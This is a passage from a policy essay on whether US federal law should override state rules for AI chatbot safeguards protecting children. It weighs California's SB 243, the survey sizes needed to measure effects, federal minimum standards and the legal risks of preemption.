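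Supporters of state laws reply that Congress might replace working protections with weaker ones, or with nothing. They also argue that states can try different rules and copy what works. Senator Steve Padilla, who wrote California's SB 243, told Tech Policy Press that a state as large as his can set standards that affect the rest of the country (*States Step In Where Congress Stalls on AI Safeguards for Kids*).

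Padilla's point weakens the argument for experiments. If companies apply California's rules everywhere because one product is cheaper to run than two, children in other states gain protection, but researchers lose the comparison between states that would show whether the rules work.

Even when states differ, small surveys will miss moderate effects. In a 2023 federal survey, about 9.5% of American high school students reported a suicide attempt. If one state's rule cut that to 8.5% and a similar state's rate stayed the same, researchers would need to survey about 13,000 students in each state for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Many states survey only a few thousand. States would learn more by asking the same questions about chatbot use and pooling the answers, or by requiring companies to introduce a new safeguard for randomly chosen users first.

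Congress could also set a national minimum and let states go further, as it did with medical privacy. Every child would get basic protection at once and states could still try stricter rules, though companies would face some differences between states. A temporary override of state rules, like the one in the Trahan–Obernolte draft, would limit the damage from a bad national rule, but its three-year term is long for products that companies revise every few months.

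National rules also carry a legal risk. Courts have blocked many state laws on children's online safety under the First Amendment, and Axios' *Congress ramps up bipartisan AI efforts* (2026) described the CHATBOT Act as an early test of whether Congress can write rules that survive in court. If Congress overrode the state laws and a court then struck down the federal safeguards but left the override in place, children would lose both sets of protections. Congress could prevent this by writing into the statute that state laws apply again if the federal safeguards are struck down.
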